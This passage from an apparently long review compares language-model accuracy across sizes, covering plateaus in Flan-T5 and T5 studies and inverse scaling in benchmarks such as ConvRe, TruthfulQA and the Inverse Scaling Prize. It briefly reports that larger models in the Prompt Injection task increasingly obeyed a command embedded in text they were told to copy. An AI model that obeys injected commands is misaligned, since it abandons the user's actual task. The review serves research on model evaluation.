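| text-davinci-001 | 33.5 | Flan-T5 Large | 43.9 |
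| text-davinci-002 | 43.8 | Flan-T5 XL | 46.1 |
| text-davinci-003 | 43.2 | Flan-T5 XXL | 48.9 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 48.6 | Flan-UL2 | 50.0 |

Text-ada-001 has scores for only 12 of these tasks because it often failed to follow the instructions on the rest. It averaged 31.3 on those 12, while text-davinci-001, which is hundreds of times larger by the study's estimate, averaged 30.5.

The classification scores are weaker evidence against a benefit from size than they look, because all of the models up to text-davinci-001 were close to guessing and the scores can't rank them. Ziems and colleagues also had experts rate how faithful the smaller OpenAI models' answers were on five writing tasks, such as explaining the implied message of a misleading headline. On a scale of 1 to 5, the ratings average 1.7 for text-ada-001, 2.4 for text-babbage-001, 2.8 for text-curie-001 and 2.4 for text-davinci-001.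 Size did improve writing, at least up to curie, though the classification scores didn't show it.

The largest improvement was from text-davinci-001 to text-davinci-002, which Ziems and colleagues assume are the same size. Text-davinci-002 scored about 11 points higher in macro-F1. Its base model was trained on both code and ordinary text, and text-davinci-002 also had more instruction data. Ziems and colleagues conclude that differences in training helped the OpenAI models more than size did. They warn that the sizes are estimates, based partly on community guesses and partly on the assumption that every model derived from davinci has the same number of parameters. OpenAI had not disclosed the actual sizes.

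They also saw little benefit from GPT-4 over GPT-3.5, but GPT-4's scores are suspiciously low. According to the scores reprinted by Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, GPT-4 scored 26.9 on misinformation, 21.2 on semantic change and 6.4 on empathy. Always giving the same answer would score 33.3 on each of the first two tasks and 16.7 on empathy. A model as strong as GPT-4 is unlikely to be worse at spotting misinformation than Flan-T5 Small, so many of its answers were probably in a form that the scoring didn't accept. The comparison with GPT-3.5 therefore shows little about the effect of size.

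The study's figures also disagree with one another in places:

- **Stance:** the text gives 76.0 as the highest score for detecting whether a tweet supports a politician, but the list of best models gives 72.0, from GPT-3.5. The 76.0 matches GPT-4's score as Ibrahim and Zaki reprint it.
- **Power and politeness:** the list of best models credits GPT-4 with 59.7 for telling which Wikipedia editors are administrators. Ibrahim and Zaki reprint 59.7 as its politeness score, and 42.0 for power.
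- **Implicit hate:** the list credits Flan-UL2 with 32.3, while the table of few-shot results gives that score to Flan-T5 XL and 32.0 to Flan-UL2.
- **Human feedback:** the 2023 version found that training on human feedback did not systematically help classification. The revised version reports an average gain of 3.5 points.

None of these changes the Flan-T5 averages. They do make small differences among the OpenAI models hard to trust.

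### The same test items in 2026

Ibrahim and Zaki gave 18 of the tasks to 19 current language models and several specialised labelling models, using the same test items and almost the same prompts. Their results help distinguish the limits of the Flan-T5 models from the limits of the tests.

| Task | Best Flan-T5 size | Its score | Best 2026 model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative language | XXL | 53.2 | 92.5 |
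| Semantic change | Large | 56.9 | 84.9 |
| Misinformation | XXL | 69.6 | 83.9 |
| Discourse acts | XXL | 50.6 | 71.1 |
| Humour | XL | 56.9 | 69.3 |
| Emotion | Large | 69.7 | 61.9 |
| Empathy | XXL | 35.9 | 31.4 |

On semantic change, newer models score 28 points above Large, so a ceiling on the test can't explain the fall from Large to XXL. Scores on misinformation also flattened well below the highest possible score. Current models do seem to be near the limit of the misinformation task, since all 19 language models scored between 78.7 and 83.9, and a headline alone may not be enough to decide the remaining cases.

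The emotion task is the exception. Flan-T5 Base, with 250 million parameters, scored 63.8, higher than every 2026 model. The answer key is a large part of the problem. Ziems and colleagues looked at 50 items on which all the models they examined disagreed with the key, and judged at least 18 of the labels to be wrong. In other cases two labels were reasonable. For example, the key marks "i feel that the sweet team really accomplished that" as love, but joy would be equally reasonable. A model that reads emotions better can therefore lose points. Flan-T5 may also have seen similarly labelled texts in training, and Ziems and colleagues warn that leaked test data could inflate scores in general. Scores on this task probably level off from Base upward more because of the labels than because of the models' abilities.

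## Single-dataset tests of Flan-T5 and T5 at several sizes

An average over 19 tasks can keep rising after some of the tasks have stopped improving. Studies of a single dataset, or a few similar ones, show more clearly where improvement stops. The clearest reported plateau is in relation extraction, which means identifying how two people or things named in a sentence are related.

### Relation extraction

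*Evaluating the Robustness to Instructions of Large Language Models* (Ni, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested all five Flan-T5 sizes zero-shot on four relation extraction datasets. It posed each problem in two forms, with the same sentences and correct answers in both. For example, one sentence describes Richard Gage as a long-standing member of the American Institute of Architects. In the question form, the model chooses between statements such as "Richard Gage is the employee of American Institute of Architects". In the label form, it chooses from a list of codes such as "per:employee_of". Only the question form was familiar to Flan-T5, because its instruction tuning included plenty of question answering but no relation extraction.

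The table gives F1 scores for the two largest models, averaged over four wordings of each instruction.

| Dataset | Question form, XL | Question form, XXL | Label form, XL | Label form, XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED | 51.6 | 53.2 | 55.7 | 49.1 |
| Re-TACRED | 65.1 | 66.8 | 50.6 | 49.8 |
| TACREV | 53.7 | 51.5 | 56.8 | 51.3 |
| SemEval | 35.6 | 35.0 | 30.9 | 16.1 |
| Mean | 51.5 | 51.6 | 48.5 | 41.6 |

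XXL has almost four times as many parameters as XL, but their average scores in the question form are the same. Each dataset had 1,000 test examples, so the standard error of a score is roughly 1.5 points, and none of the four differences is clearly distinguishable from zero. A true gain of a point or two is still possible, and Zhou and colleagues measured a gain of about that size on MMLU from XL to XXL.

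In the label form, XXL scored lower than XL on all four datasets, and the 15-point drop on SemEval is far too large to be sampling error. XXL's scores also varied more with the wording than XL's did. On some of the social science tasks, XXL seemed to give one answer almost every time. Something similar could have happened here, but Ni and colleagues did not break down its wrong answers.

They conclude that Flan-T5 improves up to about 3 billion parameters. The evidence is weaker for the three smaller models, because their scores were published only as a chart. They do list how much each model's score varied between wordings, and for the question form these figures are identical for Small, Base and Large on TACRED (1.21) and on TACREV (1.63). Such exact matches are unlikely, so there may be a copying error. They also state that every model did worse in the label form, although XL did 3 to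 4 points better in that form on two of the datasets.

The plateau applies to these datasets and perhaps to similar ones. TACREV and Re-TACRED are revised versions of TACRED, so the four datasets are closer to two independent tests than four. In the question form, XL scored 13.5 points higher on Re-TACRED than on TACRED, so revising the dataset changed the score far more than moving to XXL did. SemEval is harder partly because the model has to choose among 19 options.

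### Entities, events and records

*Unified Text Structuralization with Instruction-tuned Language Models* (Ni, Li and Li, 2023) tested the sizes from Base to XXL on ACE2005, a collection of news, conversations and web text in which people have marked entities, relations and events. The models were given an instruction but no worked examples. The last row gives the best scores the paper lists for specialised models trained on the dataset.

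| Model | Entities (F1) | Relations (F1) | Events (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 12.7 | 16.6 | 6.4 |
| Large | 21.8 | 20.5 | 19.1 |
| XL | 29.3 | 37.0 | 29.3 |
| XXL | 40.8 | 33.9 | 26.5 |
| Specialised models | 90.9 | 73.0 | 71.8 |

Relation extraction again stopped improving at XL, on different texts and with a different prompt. Event extraction also stopped improving at XL. Both scores fell by about 3 points at XXL, which may be noise, but there is no sign of a gain, even though the specialised models scored much higher. Entity extraction kept improving, gaining about 18 points per tenfold increase in parameters from Base to Large, 13 from Large to XL and 20 from XL to XXL.

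The same researchers asked the models to turn whole texts into records, using 100 Wikipedia biographies and 100 basketball reports. From a footballer's biography, for instance, a model should produce pairs such as "Club: bidvest wits". People judged both the key (the kind of information) and the value (the information itself).

| Model | Biographies: keys (F1) | Biographies: values (F1) | Basketball: keys (F1) | Basketball: values (F1) |
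|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 37.7 | 29.2 | 20.2 | 13.5 |
| Large | 34.4 | 29.6 | 24.5 | 17.2 |
| XL | 42.8 | 37.2 | 34.5 | 36.6 |
| XXL | 62.4 | 60.1 | 38.2 | 33.8 |

XXL did best on three of the four measures, and on biographies it was about 20 points ahead of XL. That lead is doubtful because another table in the study, for the same biographies, models and method, puts XXL only 3 points ahead. The scores for values in that table are 43.7, 48.8, 73.2 and 76.2. The researchers also rated how well structured the outputs were, and the four ratings for biographies in one table (28, 43, 55 and 62) are the same as those for basketball reports in the other. They probably mislabelled some results. XXL comes first on biographies in both tables, but how the scores rise with model size is uncertain.

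The prompt affected the scores here too. With worked examples instead of an instruction, XXL scored 36.3 for biography keys, below XL's 40.8.

### Reasoning over retrieved statements

Larger models also kept their advantage when they had to combine several facts. *Can Retriever-Augmented Language Models Reason?* (BehnamGhader, Miret and Reddy, 2022) uses science questions from the EntailmentBank dataset. To answer what type of body Phobos is, for example, a model has to combine the statements that Phobos orbits Mars, that Mars is a planet and that moons orbit planets. Each question comes with up to 25 statements, some of them irrelevant. A separate program, the retriever, selects the statements most similar to the question and passes them to Flan-T5.

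XXL reached an F1 of 51.8 and Base reached 39.7, a gain of about 7 points per tenfold increase in parameters. F1 here measures how well the words in a model's answers match those in the expected answers. The researchers report that larger models also did better on an easier version of the dataset and on StrategyQA. They show scores for the other sizes only in charts, so it is hard to tell whether the gain slows between XL and XXL.

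One limit on how high any size could score was the retriever, which was the same for every model. In a check with Base, it missed at least one necessary statement for 85% of the 340 questions. Base answered 19% of those questions correctly, compared with 34% of the rest.

The scoring also held down the results, because a model that answers "extinct" when the key has "extinction" gets no credit. In a sample of 50 answers from Flan-T5, 32% were correct but had low scores. Even when the researchers supplied a single statement that contained the answer, so that no reasoning was necessary, they put the upper limit at only 59.7. XXL was only 8 points below that practical limit, so scores might have appeared to level off there with a larger model.

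XXL's advantage did not carry over to a method in which the model writes its own search queries and retrieves statements in several rounds. GPT-3.5 did better with this method than without it, but the Flan-T5 models did worse. XXL often repeated the original question as its query and tended to include everything it had retrieved in the answer.

### Comparing the sizes of objects

In *POSQA*, Shu, Han and colleagues (2023) tested Small to XL on 12,000 questions about the relative sizes of 92 things, from a proton to the universe. Half ask which of two things is bigger or smaller, and half ask for a yes or no, as in "Is a proton bigger than an atom?" Chance accuracy is 50% in both halves.

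| Question and information given | Small | Base | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Which", no sizes given | 51% | 51% | 63% | 72% |
| Yes or no, no sizes given | 51% | 50% | 56% | 58% |
| "Which", true sizes in the prompt | 52% | 56% | 77% | 88% |
| Yes or no, true sizes in the prompt | 50% | 50% | 62% | 87% |
| "Which", sizes swapped | 52% | 49% | 32% | 18% |

On the "which" questions, accuracy stays at chance up to Base, then rises by 24 points per tenfold increase in parameters from Base to Large and by 16 from Large to XL. The 6,000 questions reuse the same 92 things, so this slowdown is less certain than their number suggests. The results show no sign of a plateau by 3 billion parameters, and Shu and colleagues did not test XXL.

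The yes-or-no questions cover the same comparisons, but scores on them rise much less with model size. Small and Base had macro-F1 scores of 34 and 35, close to the 33 that a constant answer would get. XL's 58% clearly understates its ability to compare the sizes of things, since it got 72% when it had to name the larger or smaller one.

Accuracy rose more steeply with model size for both kinds of question when the prompt included the true sizes. The models no longer had to remember the facts, so part of what improves with model size is the ability to use the prompt. That ability also explains the last row, where Shu and colleagues swapped the two sizes. The larger models scored far below chance because they relied on the false information, as they might on datasets built to mislead them.

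### Fine-tuning on dialogue with citations

None of these studies trained the models on the test task. Fine-tuning could make size matter less, because a small model may learn everything a narrow task requires from thousands of examples. In a study of dialogue, larger models did no better than the smallest one tested.

*Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (Pandya, 2026) fine-tuned Base, Large and XL to answer in English and Hindi from numbered passages and cite the passage they used. The English test had 4,029 items. BLEU and ROUGE-1 measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer, and BERTScore estimates how close the two are in meaning. All scores are out of 100 and come from the third of four training stages.

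| Model | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 Base | 17.0 | 34.9 | 88.9 | 98.0 |
| Flan-T5 Large | 17.1 | 34.8 | 88.9 | 98.0 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 17.7 | 36.3 | 89.1 | 98.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.5 | 42.1 | 90.1 | 98.0 |

XL has more than 11 times as many parameters as Base, but its largest lead is 1.4 points. Citation F1 was too close to its limit to distinguish the models, since Mistral 7B also scored 98.0 and Base scored 96.0 before any training. The other measures still had room for improvement. Gemma 2 2B, a decoder-only model smaller than XL, scored almost 6 points higher on ROUGE-1. The plateau therefore comes from the Flan-T5 models or from how Pandya trained them.

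After the second stage of training, XL returned empty text for every test item, which Pandya attributes to too high a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). XL recovered in the third stage, but its score may understate what a 3-billion-parameter model can do. In Hindi, XL's ROUGE-1 was 63.6, below Base's 69.1, but this is weak evidence about size in general because T5 was pretrained on English web text.

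Size also seems to matter little in a classification task with plenty of training examples. *A Comparative Study of Task Adaptation Techniques of Large Language Models* reports an F1 of 90.7 for fine-tuned Flan-T5 XXL when sorting texts by United Nations development goal. BERT, an older and much smaller model, reached 87.2. The two models also differ in design and pretraining, so the 3.5-point gap is at best a rough estimate of the effect of size.

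### Semantic parsing

In *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2022) show that a plateau can depend on the training method. Semantic parsing means translating a sentence into a formal expression that a computer can run, such as a database query. Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a model may have seen requests to schedule a meeting and requests to look up someone's manager, but never a request to schedule a meeting with one's manager.

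The researchers adapted the five original T5 models, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, using fine-tuning and prompt tuning separately. Fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, while prompt tuning keeps them fixed and trains a sequence of 100 artificial tokens placed before every input. The table gives the percentage of expressions that were exactly right, averaged over the parts of each dataset that test new combinations (for SMCalFlow-CS, only those that combine two kinds of request).

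| Dataset | Method | Small | Base | Large | 3B | 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COGS (artificial sentences) | Fine-tuning | 88.7 | 90.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 89.8 |
| | Prompt tuning | 66.1 | 87.5 | 90.0 | 90.5 | 89.5 |
| CFQ (questions about films) | Fine-tuning | 27.8 | 31.8 | 38.7 | 39.4 | 36.7 |
| | Prompt tuning | 0.0 | 0.7 | 9.7 | 26.4 | 38.1 |
| GeoQuery (questions about geography) | Fine-tuning | 70.4 | 71.7 | 72.6 | 68.8 | 69.8 |
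| | Prompt tuning | 57.5 | 62.6 | 66.6 | 68.9 | 78.3 |
| SMCalFlow-CS (calendar requests) | Fine-tuning | 37.4 | 41.4 | 31.0 | 36.8 | 34.8 |
| | Prompt tuning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.2 |

Fine-tuned T5 models show no clear gain above the Large size on any dataset, but with prompt tuning, scores still rise at 11 billion parameters on every dataset except COGS. On GeoQuery, the prompt-tuned 11-billion-parameter model beats every fine-tuned T5 by more than 5 points, so the plateau in fine-tuned scores there doesn't reflect a limit of the test or of what the model can do.

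The errors suggest that large fine-tuned models overfit, reproducing patterns from the training examples that don't fit the new cases. When asked which river flows through a place, the largest model produced the expression for a river located there. In the training data, "river" came before "located in" 51 times and before "passes through" 4 times. In 72% of this model's errors on that part of GeoQuery, the wrong sequence was more common in the training data than the right one. When asked to schedule a meeting with "my team", Small correctly invited the team, while the 11-billion-parameter model made "Team Meeting" the title of the event.

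The set-up may explain some of the contrast between the methods. Qiu and colleagues chose the learning rates for fine-tuning by testing Base, and those for prompt tuning by testing the 3-billion-parameter model. This could favour small models in fine-tuning and large ones in prompt tuning. They also trained each model only once on each part of each dataset. With about 330 test questions in each part of GeoQuery, differences of 2 or 3 points are weak evidence that one size is better than another.

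### Literary style

Larger models can still be more accurate after fine-tuning. In *Looking for the Inner Music*, Hicke and Mimno fine-tuned Small, Base, Large and XL to identify the author or genre of 20- to 50-word passages from novels. Accuracy rose with each increase in size. XL picked the right author out of 27 more than half the time, and the right genre out of five more than 70% of the time.

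Part of this came from recognising particular novels. On passages from books left out of training, XL identified the author roughly 24% of the time, about 6.5 times the rate expected by chance, and the genre 50% of the time, about 2.5 times chance.

Hicke and Mimno also note that the gain per parameter shrank as the models grew, but this would happen even if every tenfold increase in size raised accuracy by the same amount. If that amount were 10 points, going from 80 to 800 million parameters would add 10 points for 720 million extra parameters, and the next 10 points would take 7.2 billion more. The scores for individual sizes appear only in a chart, so the actual gain per tenfold increase is hard to calculate.

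### Where the gains stop

| Test | Sizes | Method | Where gains stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation extraction, question form | Small to XXL | Zero-shot | XL |
| Relation extraction, label form | Small to XXL | Zero-shot | XL, then scores fall |
| ACE2005 relations and events | Base to XXL | Zero-shot | XL |
| ACE2005 entities | Base to XXL | Zero-shot | Still rising at XXL |
| Records from biographies | Base to XXL | Zero-shot | Still rising at XXL, by an uncertain amount |
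| Records from basketball reports | Base to XXL | Zero-shot | XL for values; keys still rising at XXL |
| EntailmentBank | Small to XXL | Retrieved statements in the prompt | Still rising at XXL |
| POSQA, "which" questions | Small to XL | Zero-shot | Still rising at XL |
| Dialogue with citations, English | Base to XL | Fine-tuning | Base |
| COGS | T5 Small to 11B | Fine-tuning | Base |
| CFQ | T5 Small to 11B | Fine-tuning | Large |
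| GeoQuery and SMCalFlow-CS | T5 Small to 11B | Fine-tuning | Little or no gain at any size |
| COGS | T5 Small to 11B | Prompt tuning | Large |
| CFQ, GeoQuery and SMCalFlow-CS | T5 Small to 11B | Prompt tuning | Still rising at 11B |
| Author and genre | Small to XL | Fine-tuning | Still rising at XL |

No single property of the tasks separates those that level off from those that don't:

- **Familiar format:** XXL kept up with XL when relation extraction looked like question answering and fell behind when it didn't. Writing records was also unfamiliar, though, and XXL did best at it on biographies.
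- **Narrow output:** relation extraction and POSQA both ask for a choice from a short list, but only relation extraction had stopped improving by XL. Semantic parsing requires long outputs, and it levelled off under fine-tuning.
- **Stored knowledge:** larger models did know more about the sizes of objects. They gained even more when the prompt supplied the sizes, so knowledge can't be the whole explanation.
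- **Several reasoning steps:** this fits EntailmentBank and the maths problems on which Flan-T5 kept improving up to XXL. Combining familiar parts in a new way is also a kind of reasoning, however, and the fine-tuned T5 models stopped getting better at it.

Comparisons within a study are more informative because the models and texts stay the same. In these comparisons, gains stopped at a different model size, or accuracy followed a different trend afterwards, when researchers posed relation extraction in a different form, extracted relations instead of entities, or used fine-tuning instead of prompt tuning. A plateau is therefore specific to a combination of dataset, prompt and training method, and a different prompt or method may remove it.

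Seven studies can't show which of these four explanations matters most. The studies differ in several ways at once, most rely on one training run per size, and with four explanations and only about fifteen curves, a pattern could easily appear by chance. Three of the studies also tested nothing larger than XL, the size at which accuracy on relation extraction levelled off, so accuracy on their tasks might have levelled off there too.

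## Tests on which larger models score lower

On a few tests, larger models score lower than smaller ones from the same family, a pattern researchers call inverse scaling. Flan-T5 XXL scored below XL on relation extraction with unfamiliar instructions, though that test was not designed to make larger models fail. Researchers built or selected most of the tests below because they expected larger models to fail them. The results show that larger models can be more prone to some errors, but not how often this happens on ordinary tasks.

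### Reversed relations

In *An Investigation of LLMs' Inefficacy in Understanding Converse Relations*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced ConvRe, a benchmark of 1,240 facts covering 17 relations. They tested all five Flan-T5 sizes, six OpenAI models and two of Anthropic's Claude models on it.

ConvRe writes facts as expressions such as (sword, has part, hilt). Normally, (x, has part, y) means that x has a part called y, but in the reversed version the prompt redefines it to mean that y has a part called x. The model is given (?, has part, hilt) and has to choose the matching description from "Find an entity that has a part called hilt" and "Find an entity that hilt contains". The first is correct under the usual definition and the second under the reversed one, where the hilt is the whole and the missing entity is its part. In another task, the model is given a sentence and has to choose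 the matching expression. Random guessing would score 50% on either task.

| Model | Expression to sentence: usual | Expression to sentence: reversed | Sentence to expression: usual | Sentence to expression: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 Small | 51.8 | 46.5 | 50.1 | 49.5 |
| Flan-T5 Base | 84.6 | 17.0 | 51.2 | 50.2 |
| Flan-T5 Large | 71.5 | 26.2 | 77.3 | 21.2 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 91.5 | 7.9 | 90.6 | 17.8 |
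| Flan-T5 XXL | 79.4 | 20.7 | 97.8 | 4.8 |
| text-davinci-003 | 85.4 | 23.7 | 83.8 | 34.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 83.5 | 15.6 | 60.7 | 39.0 |
| GPT-4 | 98.7 | 16.4 | 93.6 | 17.1 |
| Claude Instant 1 | 65.7 | 52.3 | 87.2 | 26.2 |
| Claude 1 | 89.7 | 37.3 | 82.3 | 56.6 |

(The table leaves out the three smallest OpenAI models, which scored between 47 and 54 in all four columns.)

On the task of going from a sentence to an expression, Flan-T5's accuracy rises from 50% to 98% with the usual definition as model size increases, and falls from 50% to 5% with the reversed one. The other task shows the same broad trend, but less regularly. The two Claude models don't fit this trend well, because the larger one, Claude 1, did worse on one reversed task and much better on the other.

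The Flan-T5 scores in the first two columns add up to roughly 100% at each size because the definition barely affected the models' choices. XXL chose the sentence with the usual meaning 79.4% of the time under the usual definition and 79.3% of the time under the reversed one. At every size, and for a second pair of sentences, reversing the definition changed this share by about 5 points or less. The definition barely affected Small's choices either, but they were close to random, so it scored close to 50%. In this task, the larger models therefore score lower because they have learned the usual meaning better, not because they are more likely to ignore instructions.

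GPT-4 made more use of the definition than XXL did. It chose the usual meaning 98.7% of the time when that was correct and 83.6% of the time when it wasn't. But it scored lower than XXL on the reversed version, so accuracy alone gives the wrong impression of which model followed the instruction more.

Base seems instead to have matched words, choosing the option that repeated the wording of the relation, such as the word "part". The second pair of sentences swaps which option repeats that wording. With that pair, Base scored only 25.2% under the usual definition and 73.0% under the reversed one.

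### Expectations from training

Qi and colleagues suggest that larger models learn stronger associations from their training data, which interfere with their use of the definition in the prompt. They tested part of this by replacing relation names such as "has part" with "relation R" on a subset of the items. In the reversed sentence-to-expression task, accuracy rose from 13% to 62% for XL, from 1% to 25% for XXL and from 16% to 51% for GPT-4. The familiar names therefore caused many of the errors. XXL still scored far below chance, so its errors had another cause as well, perhaps the order in which an expression lists its two entities.

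Larger models don't always favor what they learned in training over the prompt. When Shu and colleagues gave false sizes for objects in the prompt, the larger Flan-T5 models answered according to those sizes more often than the smaller ones. Models may follow a false fact more readily than a new meaning for a familiar expression.

A hint that the definition might be unusual, with a reminder to check the order of the entities, helped only a little. It raised Flan-T5 XXL from 20.7% to 33.2% and GPT-4 from 16.4% to 28.8% in the expression-to-sentence task, but XXL fell from 4.8% to 2.7% in the other task. Three worked examples of reversed relations made the larger Flan-T5 models worse at choosing a sentence, with Large dropping from 26.2% to 7.7%.

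Written reasoning made a much bigger difference. With three worked examples, the hint and step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 scored 93.0% on a subset of the expression-to-sentence items. It could evidently handle a reversed definition in that task, but did not when it had to answer immediately. With the same help, it scored only 52.7% on the other task. Flan-T5 could not follow the step-by-step format, so its five sizes are missing from this comparison.

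### Common misconceptions

Larger models can also be more likely to repeat human mistakes. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a superstition or false belief. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the second-largest GPT-3 model answered that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

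One of the families tested was UnifiedQA, a set of T5 models fine-tuned on question answering. The scorers counted "no comment" as true, so they also recorded whether each answer was informative.

| Model | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA 60M | 58.0% | 49.2% | 8.0% |
| UnifiedQA 220M | 56.9% | 51.2% | 8.6% |
| UnifiedQA 770M | 49.7% | 62.3% | 12.2% |
| UnifiedQA 2.8B | 54.0% | 64.5% | 19.1% |
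| GPT-3 350M | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| GPT-3 1.3B | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| GPT-3 175B | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

Truthfulness fell steadily with size in GPT-3, but the evidence for a decline in UnifiedQA is much weaker. The largest UnifiedQA model was only 4 points less truthful than the smallest, which could be sampling error, and it gave more than twice as many answers that were both true and informative. The smaller models scored higher on truthfulness partly because their answers were less informative.

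The choice of questions also put the largest GPT-3 model at a disadvantage. Lin and colleagues tested their first questions on it and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They wrote the other 380 without this filter. On a graded truth score from 0 to 100, the largest GPT-3 model scored 12 points below the smallest across all 817 questions and 9 points below on the unfiltered ones, so the filter accounts for only part of the gap.

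A control experiment supports the explanation that the models were imitating false beliefs. When the researchers changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models gave more true answers in every family. Later results for newer models, including Gopher and InstructGPT, showed truthfulness slowly rising again at the largest sizes on a multiple-choice version of the test.

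### The Inverse Scaling Prize

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest, described in *Inverse Scaling*, to find more such cases. The top prize was $100,000. Entrants had to submit at least 300 test items and show results on GPT-3. The organisers then tested the entries on other model families, including private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that an entry would not win by showing a quirk of GPT-3 alone. Eleven of the 99 entries won third prizes. None won a higher prize, partly because many didn't show convincingly enough that the failure would matter in the real world.

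The answer keys were not to blame, since human workers agreed with at least 98% of the labels they checked in every winning task. The organisers identified four likely causes of the falling scores:

- **Strong expectations:** the prompt conflicts with something familiar. Memo Trap, for instance, asks for a quote that starts "Absence makes the heart grow" but ends in "heavy".
- **Unwanted imitation:** the model copies human errors, as in TruthfulQA. Modus Tollens tests a logical rule that people often misapply.
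- **A distracting easier task:** Sig Figs asks for a number rounded to two significant figures and also offers it rounded to two decimal places.
- **Misleading examples:** in Hindsight Neglect, every example of a sensible bet also happens to win. The final question describes a bad bet that wins, and the model has to judge whether it was a good decision.

On most of the winning tasks, scores fell as model size increased in most of the families tested. Instruction tuning didn't reliably help. In Resisting Correction, where the model has to repeat a sentence without fixing its mistakes, scores fell more steeply for some models that OpenAI and Anthropic had tuned on human feedback.

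### Curves that fall and then rise

The largest model in the original contest had 280 billion parameters. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) extended the test to Google's PaLM. The largest PaLM model has 540 billion parameters and used about five times as much training compute as any contest model. The table shows results for the ten tasks scored by accuracy. For the last column, the prompt included one worked example with step-by-step reasoning.

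| Task | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | 540B, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | 98.1 |
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | 82.5 |
| Redefine (new meanings for symbols) | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | 71.4 |
| Modus Tollens | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | 100.0 |
| Pattern Match Suppression (breaking a pattern) | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 52.2 |
| NeQA (questions with "not" added) | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | 89.0 |
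| Sig Figs | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | 32.5 |
| Into the Unknown (choosing useful information) | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 83.4 |
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | 97.1 |
| Repetitive Algebra | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | 64.5 |
| Mean | 52.7 | 36.5 | 40.3 | 55.9 | 77.1 |

Wei and colleagues classify six of the 11 tasks as U-shaped: scores fall and then rise as models grow. Scores on four others still get worse with size, and scores on Repetitive Algebra improve throughout. One of the 11 tasks, Prompt Injection, measures loss when the text a model should copy contains a new command. In the contest, very small models couldn't do the task, medium-sized ones could, and larger ones increasingly followed the command instead of copying it, so performance rose and then fell.

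A U-shaped curve doesn't mean that the largest model has solved the task. The 540-billion-parameter model beat the 1-billion one on only two of the six U-shaped tasks, Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect. The 1-billion model is also a poor baseline, because it was trained on 40 billion tokens and the others on 780 billion. The correct answer to every Modus Tollens item is "Yes", so its perfect score on that task probably reflects a constant answer, like some of the odd scores on the social science tasks.

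The researchers tentatively suggest that each task contains an easier, distracting one. A small model can do neither, so it guesses. A medium-sized model can do only the easier task, so it confidently gives the wrong answer. A large model can do the real task. In Sig Figs, small models would guess, medium-sized models would round to decimal places, and large models would round correctly. The explanation predicts that accuracy falls and then rises as models grow, but not the size at which the rise begins, and the researchers did not test it directly.

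Prompting changed many of the curves. One worked example made the four remaining declines U-shaped or flat. Step-by-step reasoning raised the largest model's mean score by about 21 points, although it lowered scores on Sig Figs and Repetitive Algebra. A fall in accuracy with size, like a plateau, can therefore depend on the prompt.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

Newer models have overcome several of these failures. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on nine of the prize tasks. All three scored above 98% on Modus Tollens, and most scores on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra were near perfect. More reasoning usually raised scores or left them unchanged, but Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on Memo Trap when it reasoned at length than when it answered directly.

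The experiment varied the amount of reasoning, not model size, so it can't show whether smaller models in these families would do even better. It also left out Prompt Injection, the kind of task on which McKenzie and colleagues thought performance was especially likely to keep getting worse as models grow.

No one seems to have published a retest of ConvRe's redefined relations on current models. The closest recent study, *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models* (Efeoglu and Paschke, 2026), tested Flan-T5 XL and four newer models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary pairs such as "child" and "father", with uneven results. Some scores were below 3%, but the question may be ambiguous. The answer key gives the relation from Aage Bohr to his father Niels as "child", but under the study's own description of "child" it would be "father". A model that consistently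 interpreted the question in the opposite direction from the answer key would score close to zero.

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 of 1,485 benchmark problems (7.7%) on which models of up to 10 billion parameters outscore models of 70 billion or more, 66.1% to 41.5%. The paper selected these problems because the smaller models did better on them, so the selection explains part of the gap.

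*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) compares smaller and larger open-weight models that process both images and text, using tests that were not designed to make larger models fail. The smaller model scored higher in a minority of comparisons, mainly in visual perception, some science and maths subjects, and spatial reasoning across several images. The researchers retested 375 of these reversals with both models reasoning step by step, and the smaller model still scored higher in some of them. They could not rule out differences in training data, including the possibility that larger models had seen more of the test questions.

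## Size comparisons inside open-weight model families

Modern open-weight families are far more accurate than Flan-T5, and their developers publish scores for each model size on the same tests. Those scores show whether accuracy gains still shrink as models grow, although models within a family differ in more than parameter count.

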